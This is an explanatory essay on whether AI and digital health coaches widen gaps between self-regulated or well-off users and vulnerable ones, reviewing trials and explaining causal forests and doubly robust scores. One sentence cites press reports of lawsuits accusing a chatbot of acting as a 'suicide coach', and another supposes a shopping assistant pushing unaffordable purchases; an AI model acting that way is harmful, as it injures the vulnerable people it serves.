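# Whether AI influence on behaviour helps the self-regulated and fails the vulnerable

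## What does it mean to say that AI influence helps some people and fails others?

AI behavioural influence is any use of an AI system that changes what people do, decide or believe. Examples include an app that reminds someone to go for a walk, a tutor that picks the next exercise, a chatbot that gives advice or argues a case, and a companion someone talks to every evening. Researchers mostly judge such systems by their average effect on everyone in a study. But if a system greatly helps people who were already managing well and does nothing for the rest, the average looks good even though the gap between the two groups grows. This concern predates AI. Krukowski, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Digital health interventions for all?*, point to evidence that dietary counselling can widen social inequalities, perhaps because it leaves so much of the work to the individual.

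Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes a year-long trial, with 368 volunteers, of an AI coach for people with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes). The app, called Sweetch, sends personalised push notifications about food, weight and exercise, and adjusts them according to how each user responds, without a human coach. Two people could receive the same app and the same digital scale and get different results. One might open the app most days, weigh herself, and end the year 5% lighter, while the other might stop using it after a few weeks and end the year at his starting weight.

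That pair is invented, but people in the trial did vary widely in how much they used the app. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, analysed 151 people from the trial's AI arm. The median user opened the app on 98 of 330 days. About one in seven barely opened it at all, and about one in eleven opened it practically every day. The third who used the app most had 2.59 times the odds of meeting the trial's diabetes-risk goal compared with the third who used it least (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 6.01, so the true figure could be modest or very large).

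People who open a health app every day for a year might well have lost the weight without one, so the link between using the coach and losing weight does not show that the coach works for those who use it. Lalani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure motivation or self-regulation. They add that early weight loss may have kept people coming back to the app, in which case the weight loss led to the use.

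Self-regulation here means the ability to set a goal, act on it, monitor oneself and correct course without outside pressure. Psychologists often use the word interchangeably with self-control, as *The ‘Operational’ Definition of Self-Control* acknowledges. When they distinguish the two, as in *Developments in early adolescents’ self-regulation*, self-regulation is the broader ability. It includes forming the goal and noticing how far off it is, while self-control is the part that directs behaviour toward the goal.

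Vulnerability means a raised chance of coming to harm or of getting no benefit. It can come from a lasting trait, a circumstance such as poverty, or a passing state such as a crisis. PROGRESS-Plus, the checklist that health researchers most often use for inequality, covers all of these. *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors* (König, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist that ranges from place of residence, occupation and education to situations that put someone at a temporary disadvantage. Weak self-regulation can make someone vulnerable, but a person can have either without the other. A night-shift worker with two small children may plan very well and still have no free hour to exercise, while a rich man who rarely follows through on his plans can hire a trainer to make sure he exercises.

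### What a trial measures

The usual way to separate the coach's effect from the user's own drive is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to the intervention or a comparison group, so the groups differ only by chance at the start, and any later difference beyond chance comes from the intervention. The difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. Nobody can observe the same person over the same year both with and without the coach, so a trial never strictly shows that the coach worked for a particular user. The closest it can get is the average effect among people who share given characteristics, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect (CATE).

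An intervention's success rate depends heavily on whom the researchers count. An intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being offered something, measured over everyone who got the offer, whether or not they took it up. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that researchers in the Sweetch trial referred 183 people to the app, of whom 171 started the programme and 117 completed it. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that 31.7% met the goal, or about 58 of the 183. If all 58 were completers, the success rate among completers would be near 50%.

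To compare studies that measure different things, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of an outcome across people. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pools trials with adolescents and young adults, puts the average effect of chatbots on health behaviour at 0.11 SD. A gain of that size would move a user from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, which is a small change. But the average would also be 0.11 SD if one user in five improved by 0.55 SD and the other four did not change.

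The comparison group also matters. The Sweetch trial randomly assigned people to the app or to a remote programme with human coaches, where 31.9% met the goal. The app did about as well as the coaches. But the trial had no untreated group, so its results don't show how many of these people would have met the goal on their own, or whether the self-regulated ones would have.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

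Someone who says that AI fails the vulnerable may mean any of the following.

1. Vulnerable people gain less than others do.
2. AI harms vulnerable people, in that it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
3. Vulnerable people are easier to move, in whatever direction the system pushes.

People often confuse the claim that AI influence helps some people more than others with the claim that it harms some people, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. The first claim is about a differential effect, meaning that the intervention changes the outcome more in one group than in another. It can be true even if everybody benefits. Testing the second claim requires a comparison with people who didn't receive the intervention, since a person whose health declined while using an app might have declined faster without it.

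The third claim, unlike the others, leaves open whether being easy to move is good or bad for the person. If a coach pushes towards exercise, the people it moves most easily gain most, which looks like the opposite of the first claim. If a shopping assistant pushes towards a purchase the user can't afford, being easy to move costs the user money. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, count an AI system as coaching when it helps with functions such as clarifying goals, planning, motivation or behaviour change, and those functions can serve any goal. They note press reports of lawsuits that accuse a chatbot of having acted as a "suicide coach". An audit, meaning a structured check of what a system does to its users, could easily pass a system on the first claim and miss the third entirely.

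### Where the gap opens

Differences in benefit can arise at three points: who the tool reaches, who keeps using it, and how much it helps those who do. *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions* uses the same three steps for weight programmes. *Equity and Accessibility of Washington State's COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification Tool* uses an existing model that adds access to the technology as a separate first step.

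A made-up example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a city offers an AI activity coach to two groups of equal size, one with strong self-regulation and one with weak. Assume that people gain nothing if the coach never reaches them or if they give it up.

| | Strong self-regulation | Weak self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physically active at the start | 50% | 30% |
| Reached by the coach | 60% | 30% |
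| Keep using it, of those reached | 50% | 25% |
| Gain among those who keep using it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Gain across the whole group | 6 points | 0.75 points |
| Physically active afterwards | 56% | 30.75% |

Multiplying the three middle rows gives each group's gain, which is 0.60 × 0.50 × 20 = 6 points for the strong group and 0.30 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.75 points for the weak one. The city's average rises from 40% active to about 43.4%, so the programme is in a sense a success. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 25.25, although neither group loses anything. The first claim is therefore true in this city and the second is false.

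At each step the strong group has a two-to-one advantage, and over the three steps these multiply to eight to one. The size of the inequality in a published result therefore depends on the step at which the researchers started counting. Among people who kept using the coach, the gains are 20 and 10 points. A trial that enrols only people the coach has already reached, and analyses them by intention to treat, would find gains of 10 and 2.5. Across the whole city the gains are 6 and 0.75. All of these figures are correct, but a company that reports results for its active users is reporting the smallest ratio between the groups.

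The example also shows that the gap narrows only if the weak group gains more than the strong one. If the city's outreach reaches 60% of the weak group too, their gain doubles to 1.5 points, but the gap still grows to 24.5. If they also stick with the coach at the same rate as the strong group, they gain 3 points and the gap is 23. If the coach also works equally well for them, the gap returns to its starting value of 20.

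The third claim can be true at the same time as the first. In the original table, the weak group's users could be so responsive that those who keep using the coach gain 40 points, twice what the strong group's users gain. The weak group as a whole would then gain 3 points, still half of the strong group's 6, because so few of its members keep using the coach.

Real programmes don't follow this pattern neatly. The same group does not always have the advantage. The protocol on weight programmes mentions British research suggesting that people in deprived circumstances may be more likely to get access to them. The steps also affect each other, since people who see results tend to keep going. Even "using it" is hard to define. Lalani and colleagues counted the days on which people opened the app, but a push notification can prompt someone to go for a walk without opening it.

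Research methods can hide part of the gap too. Krukowski and colleagues cite an analysis of 80 trials in which about 30% had a run-in period, where would-be participants had to show that they could stick to certain tasks before researchers admitted them, which is close to a test of self-regulation. People with little confidence that they can change their behaviour are also more likely to drop out later, so their outcomes are missing from the results. Few studies follow the whole chain from uptake through engagement to effectiveness. Of the 88 real-world studies that König and colleagues reviewed, 53 looked at uptake, 31 at engagement and 29 at effectiveness, and only 22 looked at more than one.

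### The stand-in problem

Unlike the city in the example, real studies seldom sort people by self-regulation, because researchers seldom measure it. Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors*, listed every characteristic by which 41 reviews of digital health programmes compared people. The list includes age (22 reviews), gender (16), place of residence (10), income (6) and education (5), but not self-regulation.

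Anyone who wants to know whether AI favours the self-regulated has to work with stand-ins, usually income, education, prior achievement or baseline behaviour (such as how active someone was before the programme). Some studies report how closely income and education are related to self-control, which is narrower than self-regulation and mostly measured by questionnaire. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. In the Dutch data of *Self-control, future orientation, smoking, and the impact of Dutch tobacco control measures*, self-control correlates 0.14 with income and 0.17 with education. In the two samples of *If the party is good, you can stay longer*, it correlates 0.04 and 0.08 with income, and roughly zero with education. The correlations are slightly higher for children, at 0.19 with family income and 0.22 with education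 level in *Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control*.

These correlations are weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, the Dutch figure of 0.17 means that someone in the less educated half of the population has about a 55% chance of also being in the lower half for self-control, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. Questionnaires are noisy, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one, but it would have to be much stronger for education to serve as a measure of self-regulation.

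Using income as a measure of self-regulation can mislead in both directions. If an app helps richer users more, the reason may be that they have spare time, a newer phone and a park nearby, not that they are better at self-regulation. If an app helps rich and poor equally, it could still be failing everyone who struggles to follow through, whatever their income. Prior achievement partly reflects the quality of someone's schooling, and a low activity level at the start may be due to a bad knee. How much people use the tool is an even worse measure, because use depends partly on how well the tool is working for them.

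Plaitano, McNeish and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to a digital therapeutic mediates the relationship between momentary self-regulation*, measured self-regulation itself. For 28 days they sent short questionnaires to the phones of 50 people with binge eating disorder and 50 regular smokers, all of whom had Laddr, an app that teaches self-regulation skills. In both groups, people who reported more perseverance on one day used the app more on the next. In the binge-eating group, more use was associated with walking more steps that same day. Among the smokers, more use was not associated with lower breath carbon monoxide, the study's measure of smoking. This is decent evidence that self-regulation contributes to the second step, sustained use. Because everyone had the app, the study can't show that it did more for the perseverant than going without it would have done.

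The study also treats self-regulation as changing from moment to moment with cravings and surroundings, whereas older research mostly treated it as a fixed trait. If that is right, even a good questionnaire at the start of a trial would sort people only roughly, because the same person could belong in the strong column of the table on Monday and the weak one by Thursday.

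## Do digital health programmes mainly help people who are already motivated or well off?

Few studies measure self-regulation, so most of what researchers know about who benefits from digital health programmes comes from comparing people by socioeconomic status (income, education, occupation or neighbourhood deprivation). There is fairly good evidence that exercise programmes favour well-off people, but the evidence is patchy in other areas. The claim that digital programmes favour motivated people rests mostly on data about who uses an app, which is much weaker evidence than it appears.

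### Exercise programmes and social position

Western, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of digital interventions for increasing physical activity*, pooled 19 randomised trials. The programmes ranged from a pedometer with monthly emails for Finnish office workers to tailored online advice for Dutch cancer patients, and the control groups got no digital programme. The reviewers split each trial's participants into a low-status and a higher-status group, often using data from its researchers, and estimated the effect on physical activity in each group.

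The low-status groups gained 0.06 SD (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.20) and the higher-status groups gained 0.34 SD (0.22 to 0.45). A gain of 0.06 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of activity to about the 52nd, and a gain of 0.34 SD to about the 63rd. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.28 SD has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.46, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

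Better-off people are also more active to begin with. Western and colleagues cite a British survey in which about 68% of adults in the least deprived fifth of the population met the physical activity guidelines, against about 50% in the most deprived fifth. A programme with the pooled effects would widen that gap without making poorer people less active, so the widening would not be evidence of harm.

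Most of these programmes ask users to regulate themselves. Self-monitoring appears in 81% of them, and goal-setting and feedback in 76% each. Western and colleagues found no link, in either status group, between a programme's effect and the type or number of techniques it used, which ranged from 2 to 12. This doesn't support the hope that such tools do most for people who don't already set goals and keep track. But with only about 20 programmes to compare, they would have detected only a strong link.

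The review is weaker because each trial drew the line between low and high status in a different place. In a Quebec trial, a family on 31,000 dollars a year counted as high status, while in a Los Angeles trial, someone on 70,000 dollars counted as low. In an Australian trial with men aged 18 to 25, the income cut-off put 85% of the programme group and 96% of the control group in the low category, presumably including many students from well-off homes. Misclassifying people more or less at random tends to shrink the difference between groups, so these errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

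The missing data worry me less for their size than for their possible direction.

 

Western and colleagues wrote twice to 49 teams whose trials might have qualified, and 30 of them could not supply the figures or did not answer. The remaining 19 trials randomised 5,419 people, but the analysis covers only 2,340 because of dropouts, unavailable data and irrelevant trial arms. If teams that had already noticed a social gap were more likely to supply their figures, the pooled gap is too large, but nobody can check this. Three trials also contributed only to the low-status average, so the two averages cover slightly different programmes. The search ended in March 2020, so the review covers pedometers, text messages and fairly simple websites and apps, but no coach built on a current language model.

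### Programmes that worked for poorer people

An average over 19 trials can hide programmes that work for poorer people. Jiang and colleagues examined 41 reviews of digital programmes for exercise, diet, sleep and sitting time, but few of these reviews could show whether such programmes exist. A handful covered income and education, four covered digital health literacy (the skill of finding health information on a device and using it), and two covered employment.

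The reviews that did compare groups mostly agree with Western and colleagues. On physical activity, five of six found low-income people at a disadvantage, and four of five found the same for less educated people. But Jiang and colleagues counted a group as disadvantaged if it had less access, took part less, stuck with the programme less or improved less, so we can't tell from their tally which of these went wrong. Some of their coding is also debatable. They list the meta-analysis by Western and colleagues as having inconsistent results on social position, although it found a clear gap. They also had low or very low confidence in 28 of the 35 systematic reviews. These reviews therefore broaden the case against digital programmes but don't strengthen it much.

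The exceptions often involve simple technology. Four of 19 reviews concluded that older adults gained at least as much from exercise programmes as younger adults, particularly from easy-to-use wearables or automated guidance. One review found that rural participants benefited when the programme ran on text messages, which need little bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues contrast the exercise result with a diet review that found positive effects in low-status groups. Diet programmes rely more on texts, calls and emails than exercise programmes do.

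That diet review, *Digital health interventions to improve eating behaviour* (Ronteltap, Bukman and colleagues, 2022), covered 17 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Eleven of them targeted only people of low socioeconomic status. Such a study can show that poorer people gained, but not whether richer people would have gained more. The diet and exercise reviews therefore don't contradict each other as much as they seem to.

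Trials that enrolled many poorer people, or reported on them separately, had mixed results. *A Scoping Review of the Mechanisms Influencing Socioeconomic Disparities in Outcomes* (Mercer, Al‐Masri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 24 studies of digital programmes for weight, diet and exercise. In a 2020 trial led by Kaur, with 668 people in a North Indian city, a programme of messages and a website, along with a kitchen calendar and cooking utensils, improved diets across social groups. In Wayne's 2015 trial, with 131 Canadians with diabetes, mostly from lower-income households, a smartphone plus a human coach improved blood sugar faster than the coach alone, but the difference was gone by six months. In Abdullah's 2025 trial in Japan, low-income participants received an activity tracker, visual feedback and financial incentives, but ended up walking less than they had at the start.

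In Spelt's 2019 trial, a six-week coaching app with a wearable tracker raised activity among low-status adults in Greece and the Netherlands, and the effect was still there at 19 weeks. This suggests that apps don't always need to come with more tangible help to work for poorer people. Spelt found no difference in the effect by social position, but a trial of 95 people could have detected only a large one.

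Smoking may be another exception. Western, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the digital health divide*, name it as an area where digital help has reduced inequality. Disadvantaged people with type 2 diabetes told interviewers that they knew more about nutrition and ate more fruit and vegetables after using EatSmart, a web and text-message programme on healthy eating. But the interview study, *Participants’ and Health Care Providers’ Insights*, had no comparison group.

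*Enhancing patient knowledge and behaviour through digital health communication*, a meta-analysis that includes non-randomised studies, reports average effects of 0.42 SD for AI-enabled tools, 0.33 SD for conventional ones and 0.35 SD for low-income and rural samples. The AI figure and the low-income figure each come from only two studies, and neither measures the effect of AI tools on low-income users in particular.

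### Are the motivated the ones who gain?

Researchers often attribute the social gap to motivation. Half of the 24 studies that Mercer and colleagues gathered discuss motivation, and 15 discuss people's surroundings and resources, such as slow phones, unsafe streets or shops without fresh vegetables. Only two formally analysed whether a proposed cause accounts for part of the gap.

In Blackman-Carr's 2018 trial, an internet weight-loss programme worked less well for African American women than for White women. Log-ins and changes in how the women regulated their eating accounted for part of the difference, which fits the idea that self-regulation matters. In Volz's 2021 study of 260 American adults, people with higher incomes lost more weight in an online programme, and stress accounted for part of that difference. Someone worried about the rent may want to lose weight as much as anyone else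 does. Krukowski and colleagues cite research showing that the link between intending to do something and doing it depends on education, and suggest that better-educated people may find it easier to turn advice into action. If so, equally motivated people could still get different results from the same app.

The most direct recent evidence on how active participants already were comes from *The Usage Effects, Effect Modifiers, and Experiences of a Web-Based App* (Rantala, Valtanen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered 6,975 Finnish adults a free app that suggests small healthy habits based on each user's answers to a questionnaire. The app had no human support, and the study had no control group. Of the people invited, 18.4% signed up and 5.5% answered enough questionnaires to be included in the analysis. The median participant was already getting 30 MET-hours of activity a week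 (a measure that weights time by intensity), compared with a recommended minimum of 12.5.

Those participants opened the app on a median of 5.5 days out of 90. On average, their diet, activity and weight were back near starting levels by day 90. But people who opened the app on nine more days than others reported a change in activity that was 3.09 MET-hours a week better (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 5.39), or about 37 minutes of moderate exercise a week.

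That link was stronger for people who were already active. The estimate implies that, for the same additional use, someone at 50 MET-hours would gain about 4.5 MET-hours a week more than someone at 15. Those two levels roughly span the middle half of the sample. The link was also stronger for people who saw more benefit in online services. Rantala and colleagues report no such pattern for education.

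This is weak evidence that apps help active people more. Rantala and colleagues tested many combinations of characteristics, outcomes and measures of use without correcting for the number of tests, so some associations should look significant by chance. The finding on prior activity held for all three measures of use, which makes a fluke less likely. But it could also arise if the app had the same proportional effect on everyone. If everyone who used the app a lot raised their activity by a tenth, someone starting at 50 MET-hours would gain 5 and someone starting at 15 would gain 1.5, so the app would seem to help active people more.

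Other evidence suggests that need can motivate people. An earlier trial gave a version of the same Finnish app to adults whom a screening questionnaire had flagged as at risk of diabetes. They used it on a median of 23 days in the first six months, and Rantala and colleagues suspect that the screening itself had made them more willing to change. *Long-Term Mobile-Based Glycemic Intervention for Secondary Prevention in Patients With Diabetes* (Song, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Chinese trial of 1,066 people with diabetes who had just had heart bypass surgery. Half of them got a phone app that sent medication reminders and a short daily health video for six months. Patients whose blood sugar was already well controlled had about half the odds of becoming active users that other patients had (odds ratio 0.54).

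Song and colleagues also report that patients with worse blood sugar at the start benefited more from being offered the app. This is the reverse of the Finnish pattern, but the benefit was not statistically significant within any single subgroup. The trial excluded people who could not read the materials or use a smartphone, so it can't show what happens to the patients who might struggle most.

### Why heavier users improve more

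Only 14.9% of the patients offered the Chinese app were active users, meaning they opened it at least 12 times in six months. The outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months as a percentage. Being offered the app lowered HbA1c by 0.13 percentage points more than usual education did (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.25), less than the 0.3 points the researchers had planned the trial to detect. Within the app group, however, every ten additional launches was associated with a fall of 0.86 points. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.86-point figure, but it would mislead customers.

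Randomisation doesn't make heavy and light users comparable, because patients chose how often to open the app. A patient who takes her pills on time is probably also more likely to open a health app. Self-selection also appears in the data, where patients with high blood sugar used the app more and had more room to improve. Blood sugar fell by an average of 0.50 points even in the control group, which did not have the app. So heavy users may have improved more partly because they included more of the patients who would have improved most anyway. Among the third of patients with the highest HbA1c at the start, active users and the rest improved by about the same amount.

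If each launch really lowered HbA1c by 0.086 points, the median 5.5 launches would have lowered a patient's HbA1c by roughly 0.47 points. Offering the app lowered it by an average of only 0.13 points, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.25.

The app could still have a large effect on active users if it helps only them. They make up 14.9% of the group, so an average benefit of 0.13 points across the group would mean about 0.87 points per active user (0.13 / 0.149). To check this, researchers would need to compare active users with the people in the control group who would have become active if offered the app, and nobody knows who those people are. Researchers could get closer by, for instance, randomly choosing half of the users to get extra prompts to open the app and seeing whether that half improves more.

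Dropout adds to the distortion. In the Finnish study, 777 of the 1,159 people who filled in the first questionnaire never filled in another. Rantala and colleagues warn that their estimates are too optimistic if people who benefited were more likely to stay. Engagement can also result from improvement rather than cause it. In the Sweetch study, for example, early weight loss may have kept people opening the app.

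### Reach, use or effect?

Better-off people have the most consistent advantage in reach, meaning who joins a programme in the first place. In the real-world studies that König and colleagues reviewed, younger people and people of higher social position were mostly more likely to take up mobile programmes. The Finnish invitees who signed up were more often educated, well paid and healthy than those who did not. *Identifying Social Media‐Based Interactions That Help Adults to Adhere to Weight Loss* covers only two studies of uptake, but in both, the people who joined were of higher status or better educated. Recruitment for research can also underrepresent Black people. Krukowski and colleagues cite an analysis in which large remote health studies in the United States recruited 9.2% fewer Black participants than census figures would predict. In a trial on weight gain after quitting smoking,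 Black volunteers had about half the odds of White volunteers of progressing from first interest to randomisation.

The evidence on continued use is mixed. In the same smoking trial, White participants weighed themselves on 3.0 days a week and other participants on 2.3, but frequency did not differ by income. In the Chinese trial, the odds of becoming an active user were about twice as high for rural patients as for urban patients, perhaps because urban patients could see a doctor more easily. Among the Finns who signed up, those who stayed to the end had slightly less education than those who left (14.9 years versus 15.5).

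The hardest step to establish is effect, meaning how much the programmes help the people who use them. Differences in reach can't explain the gap that Western and colleagues found, because it appeared among people already enrolled and randomised. Poorer participants may have used the programmes less, or benefited less when they did use them. Western and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not compare use between the groups.

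König and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the social differences in uptake mostly did not carry over into engagement or effectiveness. Their studies were observational, so part of the disagreement may come from weaker designs. The two kinds of study may also attract different people. A poor person who finds, downloads and starts using a fitness app has already got past most of the obstacles that stop others in the same position, whereas someone whom a nurse or employer recruits into a trial and sends home with a pedometer has not. Poorer users in real-world studies may therefore be unusually determined and do as well as anyone else, while the people who would have struggled never appear in the data. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, a company could find equal results among its richer and poorer users even though its app did very little for most poor people.

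## How can causal machine learning show who benefits?

Comparing people by characteristics that researchers pick in advance, such as income, education and baseline activity, works only if they pick the right ones. A trial that records 30 characteristics offers hundreds of possible subgroups. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 189 trials from top economics journals and found that 40% reported effects for at least one subgroup. Medical journals require researchers to name their subgroups before the trial starts, which prevents most false alarms but means researchers miss differences they didn't think of beforehand. Causal machine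 learning searches the data for subgroups, then uses other data to check whether they are real.

College students in the United States must renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many file late. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) analysed an experiment in New York that sent extra text and email reminders to randomly chosen students, and looked at which students the reminders helped most.

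### The effect that nobody observes

Each student has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if she would file on time with the reminders and 0 if she wouldn't, and Y(0) is the same measure without them. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if she files on time only because of the reminders, 0 if they make no difference, and −1 if they annoy her so much that she gives up. If she gets the reminders, nobody can observe Y(0), so nobody can calculate the effect on her, however much they know about her. Withholding the reminders next year doesn't solve the problem, because by then she will be a year older and will have been through another deadline.

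The CATE averages these differences over people who share given characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E is the average, X is the set of characteristics that researchers recorded before the reminders went out, and x is one set of values for them, such as 19 years old, part-time and with middling grades. Because the reminders were assigned at random, τ(x) equals the filing rate of treated students with characteristics x minus that of untreated students with the same characteristics.

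The CATE is still an average. If τ(x) is 10 percentage points, the reminders may have prompted ten in every hundred such students to act, or prompted fifteen and deterred five. The CATE also depends on which student characteristics were recorded. The New York data include age, grades, credits and enrolment but no measure of self-regulation, so no method could sort these students by self-regulation directly.

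Twenty yes-or-no characteristics make more than a million possible combinations, but the first year of the experiment had 25,167 students. Almost no student has an exact match in the other group, so researchers have to pool similar students, and the hard part is deciding which similarities matter.

### How a causal forest works

A causal forest learns those similarities from the data. Wager and Athey (2015) set out the method in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. For the reminders, it works roughly as follows.

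1. Draw a random part of the students and divide it into halves, A and B.
2. Using the outcomes of half A only, try many ways of splitting the students in two, such as grades above or below some cut-off. Keep the split that makes the estimated effect of the reminders differ most between the two sides. Split each side again in the same way, and stop when the groups get small. Every final group must contain both treated and untreated students.
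3. Sort half B into the same groups. In each group, subtract the filing rate of the untreated students from that of the treated ones.
4. Do all of this again with a new random draw, thousands of times, and average the estimates that the trees give for a student with characteristics x.

A causal tree differs from an ordinary decision tree in the splitting rule in step 2. An ordinary tree would split on whatever predicts filing. Suppose students with good grades file far more often than others, but the reminders add six points in both groups. Grades then predict filing well but don't show whom the reminders help more. If the reminders add nine points for enrolled students and two for those who have dropped out, the causal tree will split on enrolment.

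Steps 2 and 3 use separate halves because chance affects which split wins. The winning split in half A won partly because it separates students who respond from students who don't, and partly because chance exaggerated the gap in that half. Chance differences in half B are independent of those in half A, so half B's estimate of the gap is not inflated. Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it uses each person's outcome either to place splits or to estimate effects, but never for both. Each tree can therefore use only half its data for each task, but the forest draws new halves for every tree, so over thousands of trees every student's outcome is used for both.

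Averaging many trees addresses a different weakness. A single tree gives quite different estimates to students just below and just above the grade cut-off, and a slightly different sample would have put the cut-off elsewhere. The average changes gradually with grade. The version Athey and colleagues used grows 3,000 trees and counts how often each student falls in the same final group as the student of interest. It then compares treated and untreated students, weighting each by that count.

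Wager and Athey proved that the forest's estimates converge to the true τ(x) as the sample grows, and that researchers can put valid confidence intervals around them. The proof assumes that outcomes vary smoothly with the characteristics, that both treated and untreated people exist at every combination of characteristics, and that the number of characteristics stays fixed. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that the last assumption rules out the typical trial, where researchers record dozens of characteristics. They cite an older result that no method is guaranteed to learn τ(x) when the number of characteristics grows even slowly with the sample, unless researchers make strong assumptions that nobody can test. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) also warns that these methods may fail with many characteristics and few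 people.

Susan Athey, who helped invent the causal forest, seems to agree in practice. She and her co-authors on the reminder study write that the theory often needs a very large sample to be a useful guide, and they do not rely on it even with tens of thousands of students. They treat the forest's output as a rough ranking that still needs checking.

### A score for each person

Checking a weather forecast is easy, since it either rains or doesn't. An estimated effect has no such answer to compare it with. Statisticians get round this with a number for each person that is badly wrong for that person but right on average over many similar people. The usual choice is the doubly robust score, which Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, write in this form:

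Γ = m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + [(W − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))] × (Y − m(x, W))

W is 1 if the person got the treatment and 0 if not, and Y is the actual outcome. A model's prediction of the outcome for people with characteristics x is m(x, w), with the treatment (w = 1) or without it (w = 0). The probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment is e(x).

The first part, m(x, 1) − m(x, 0), is the model's estimate of the effect. The last part, Y − m(x, W), is the model's error for this person, and adding it corrects the estimate. The fraction in the middle adjusts for how often people like this end up in each group. It equals 1/e(x) for a treated person and −1/(1 − e(x)) for an untreated one. In the second year of the New York experiment, 86% of students got the reminders, so each untreated student's error counts about seven times, because she represents the many who might have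 gone untreated.

Take a student with an even chance of getting the reminders. The model predicts a 40% chance that she files without them and a 46% chance with them. If she gets them and files, her score is 0.06 + 2 × (1 − 0.46) = 1.14. If she gets them and doesn't file, it is 0.06 + 2 × (0 − 0.46) = −0.86. Neither number could be her own effect. Now suppose the 40% is right, but 50% of such students file when they get the reminders. Scores then average 0.14 for treated students and 0.06 for untreated ones, or 0.10 overall. That is the true effect, 50% minus 40%, although the model predicted an effect of 0.06.

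The score is called "doubly robust" because its average is right if either m or e is right. If m is right, the misses average zero however they are weighted, and if e is right, the weighted misses exactly cancel the errors in m on average. In a randomised trial, researchers know e because they set it themselves, so a poor model of m only makes the estimate less precise. Without randomisation, they must estimate both functions from the data. If an unrecorded factor affects both who gets the treatment and who does well, the score is wrong, and researchers can't tell this from the formula.

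Researchers must also train m without data from the person being scored, or the model's error for that person will look too small. They therefore split the sample into parts, often ten, and score each part with a model fitted on the others.

### Are the differences real?

Noise makes a causal forest's estimates differ from person to person even when the true effect is the same for everyone. To tell real differences from noise, researchers fit the forest on one part of the data and check it on another. Chernozhukov and colleagues propose three such checks, which work for any prediction method.

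The calibration test produces a slope that measures how much of the predicted spread shows up in the new data. If the model predicts a gap of ten points between two people, a slope of 1 means that people like them differ by ten points on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that they differ by five. A slope of 0 means that the predictions are noise, or that there were no differences to find.

A more direct check is to rank people in the new data by their predicted benefit, divide them into four or five equal groups, and compare treated and untreated people within each group to measure the effect. If the ranking is accurate, the group with the highest predictions gains most. Researchers can then compare the average characteristics of the groups that gained most and least.

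Chernozhukov and colleagues tried these checks on a campaign to raise child immunisation in the Indian state of Haryana. Twenty-five villages got a package of phone credit for parents, reminders, and well-connected locals who spread the word, and 78 villages got none of it. On average, about 9.1 children a month completed their vaccinations in villages with the package, compared with 6.6 in villages without it. The slopes for the two best prediction methods were 1.09 and 0.92, close to the perfect value of 1. In the fifth of villages with the highest predictions, the package added about 12 children a month by one method and 9 by the other. In the fifth with the lowest predictions, it reduced the number by about 8 and 6 respectively. The villages that gained most had low immunisation beforehand.

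In Haryana, the places furthest behind gained most, and the campaign may have done harm where people were already vaccinating their children. Chernozhukov and colleagues speculate that the small payments undermined parents' own motivation. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because a fifth of the treated villages is only five villages. The estimated loss of 8 children a month is also larger than the average of 6.6 in untreated villages, so it can be right only if those five villages had been doing far better than average.

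The characteristics of the people who benefit most can also be misleading. In their other example, a trial of small loans to 5,551 households in rural Morocco, the loans affected borrowing, output and profit more for some households than for others. Household characteristics explained 16% to 35% of the difference between the most and least affected groups (by one method). The pair of neighbouring villages where a household lived explained 94% to 98%. Who benefited therefore depended mostly on location, perhaps because some places had a good branch manager. Similarly, a health app might seem to work for motivated people when it actually works for people who live near a park.

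A single division of the data may also give a good result by chance, and a researcher could keep dividing until the results looked good. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the analysis over 100 random divisions, report the median result, and double the median p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference). In other examples they tried, a simple split of the sample seemed to show differences, but their procedure found none.

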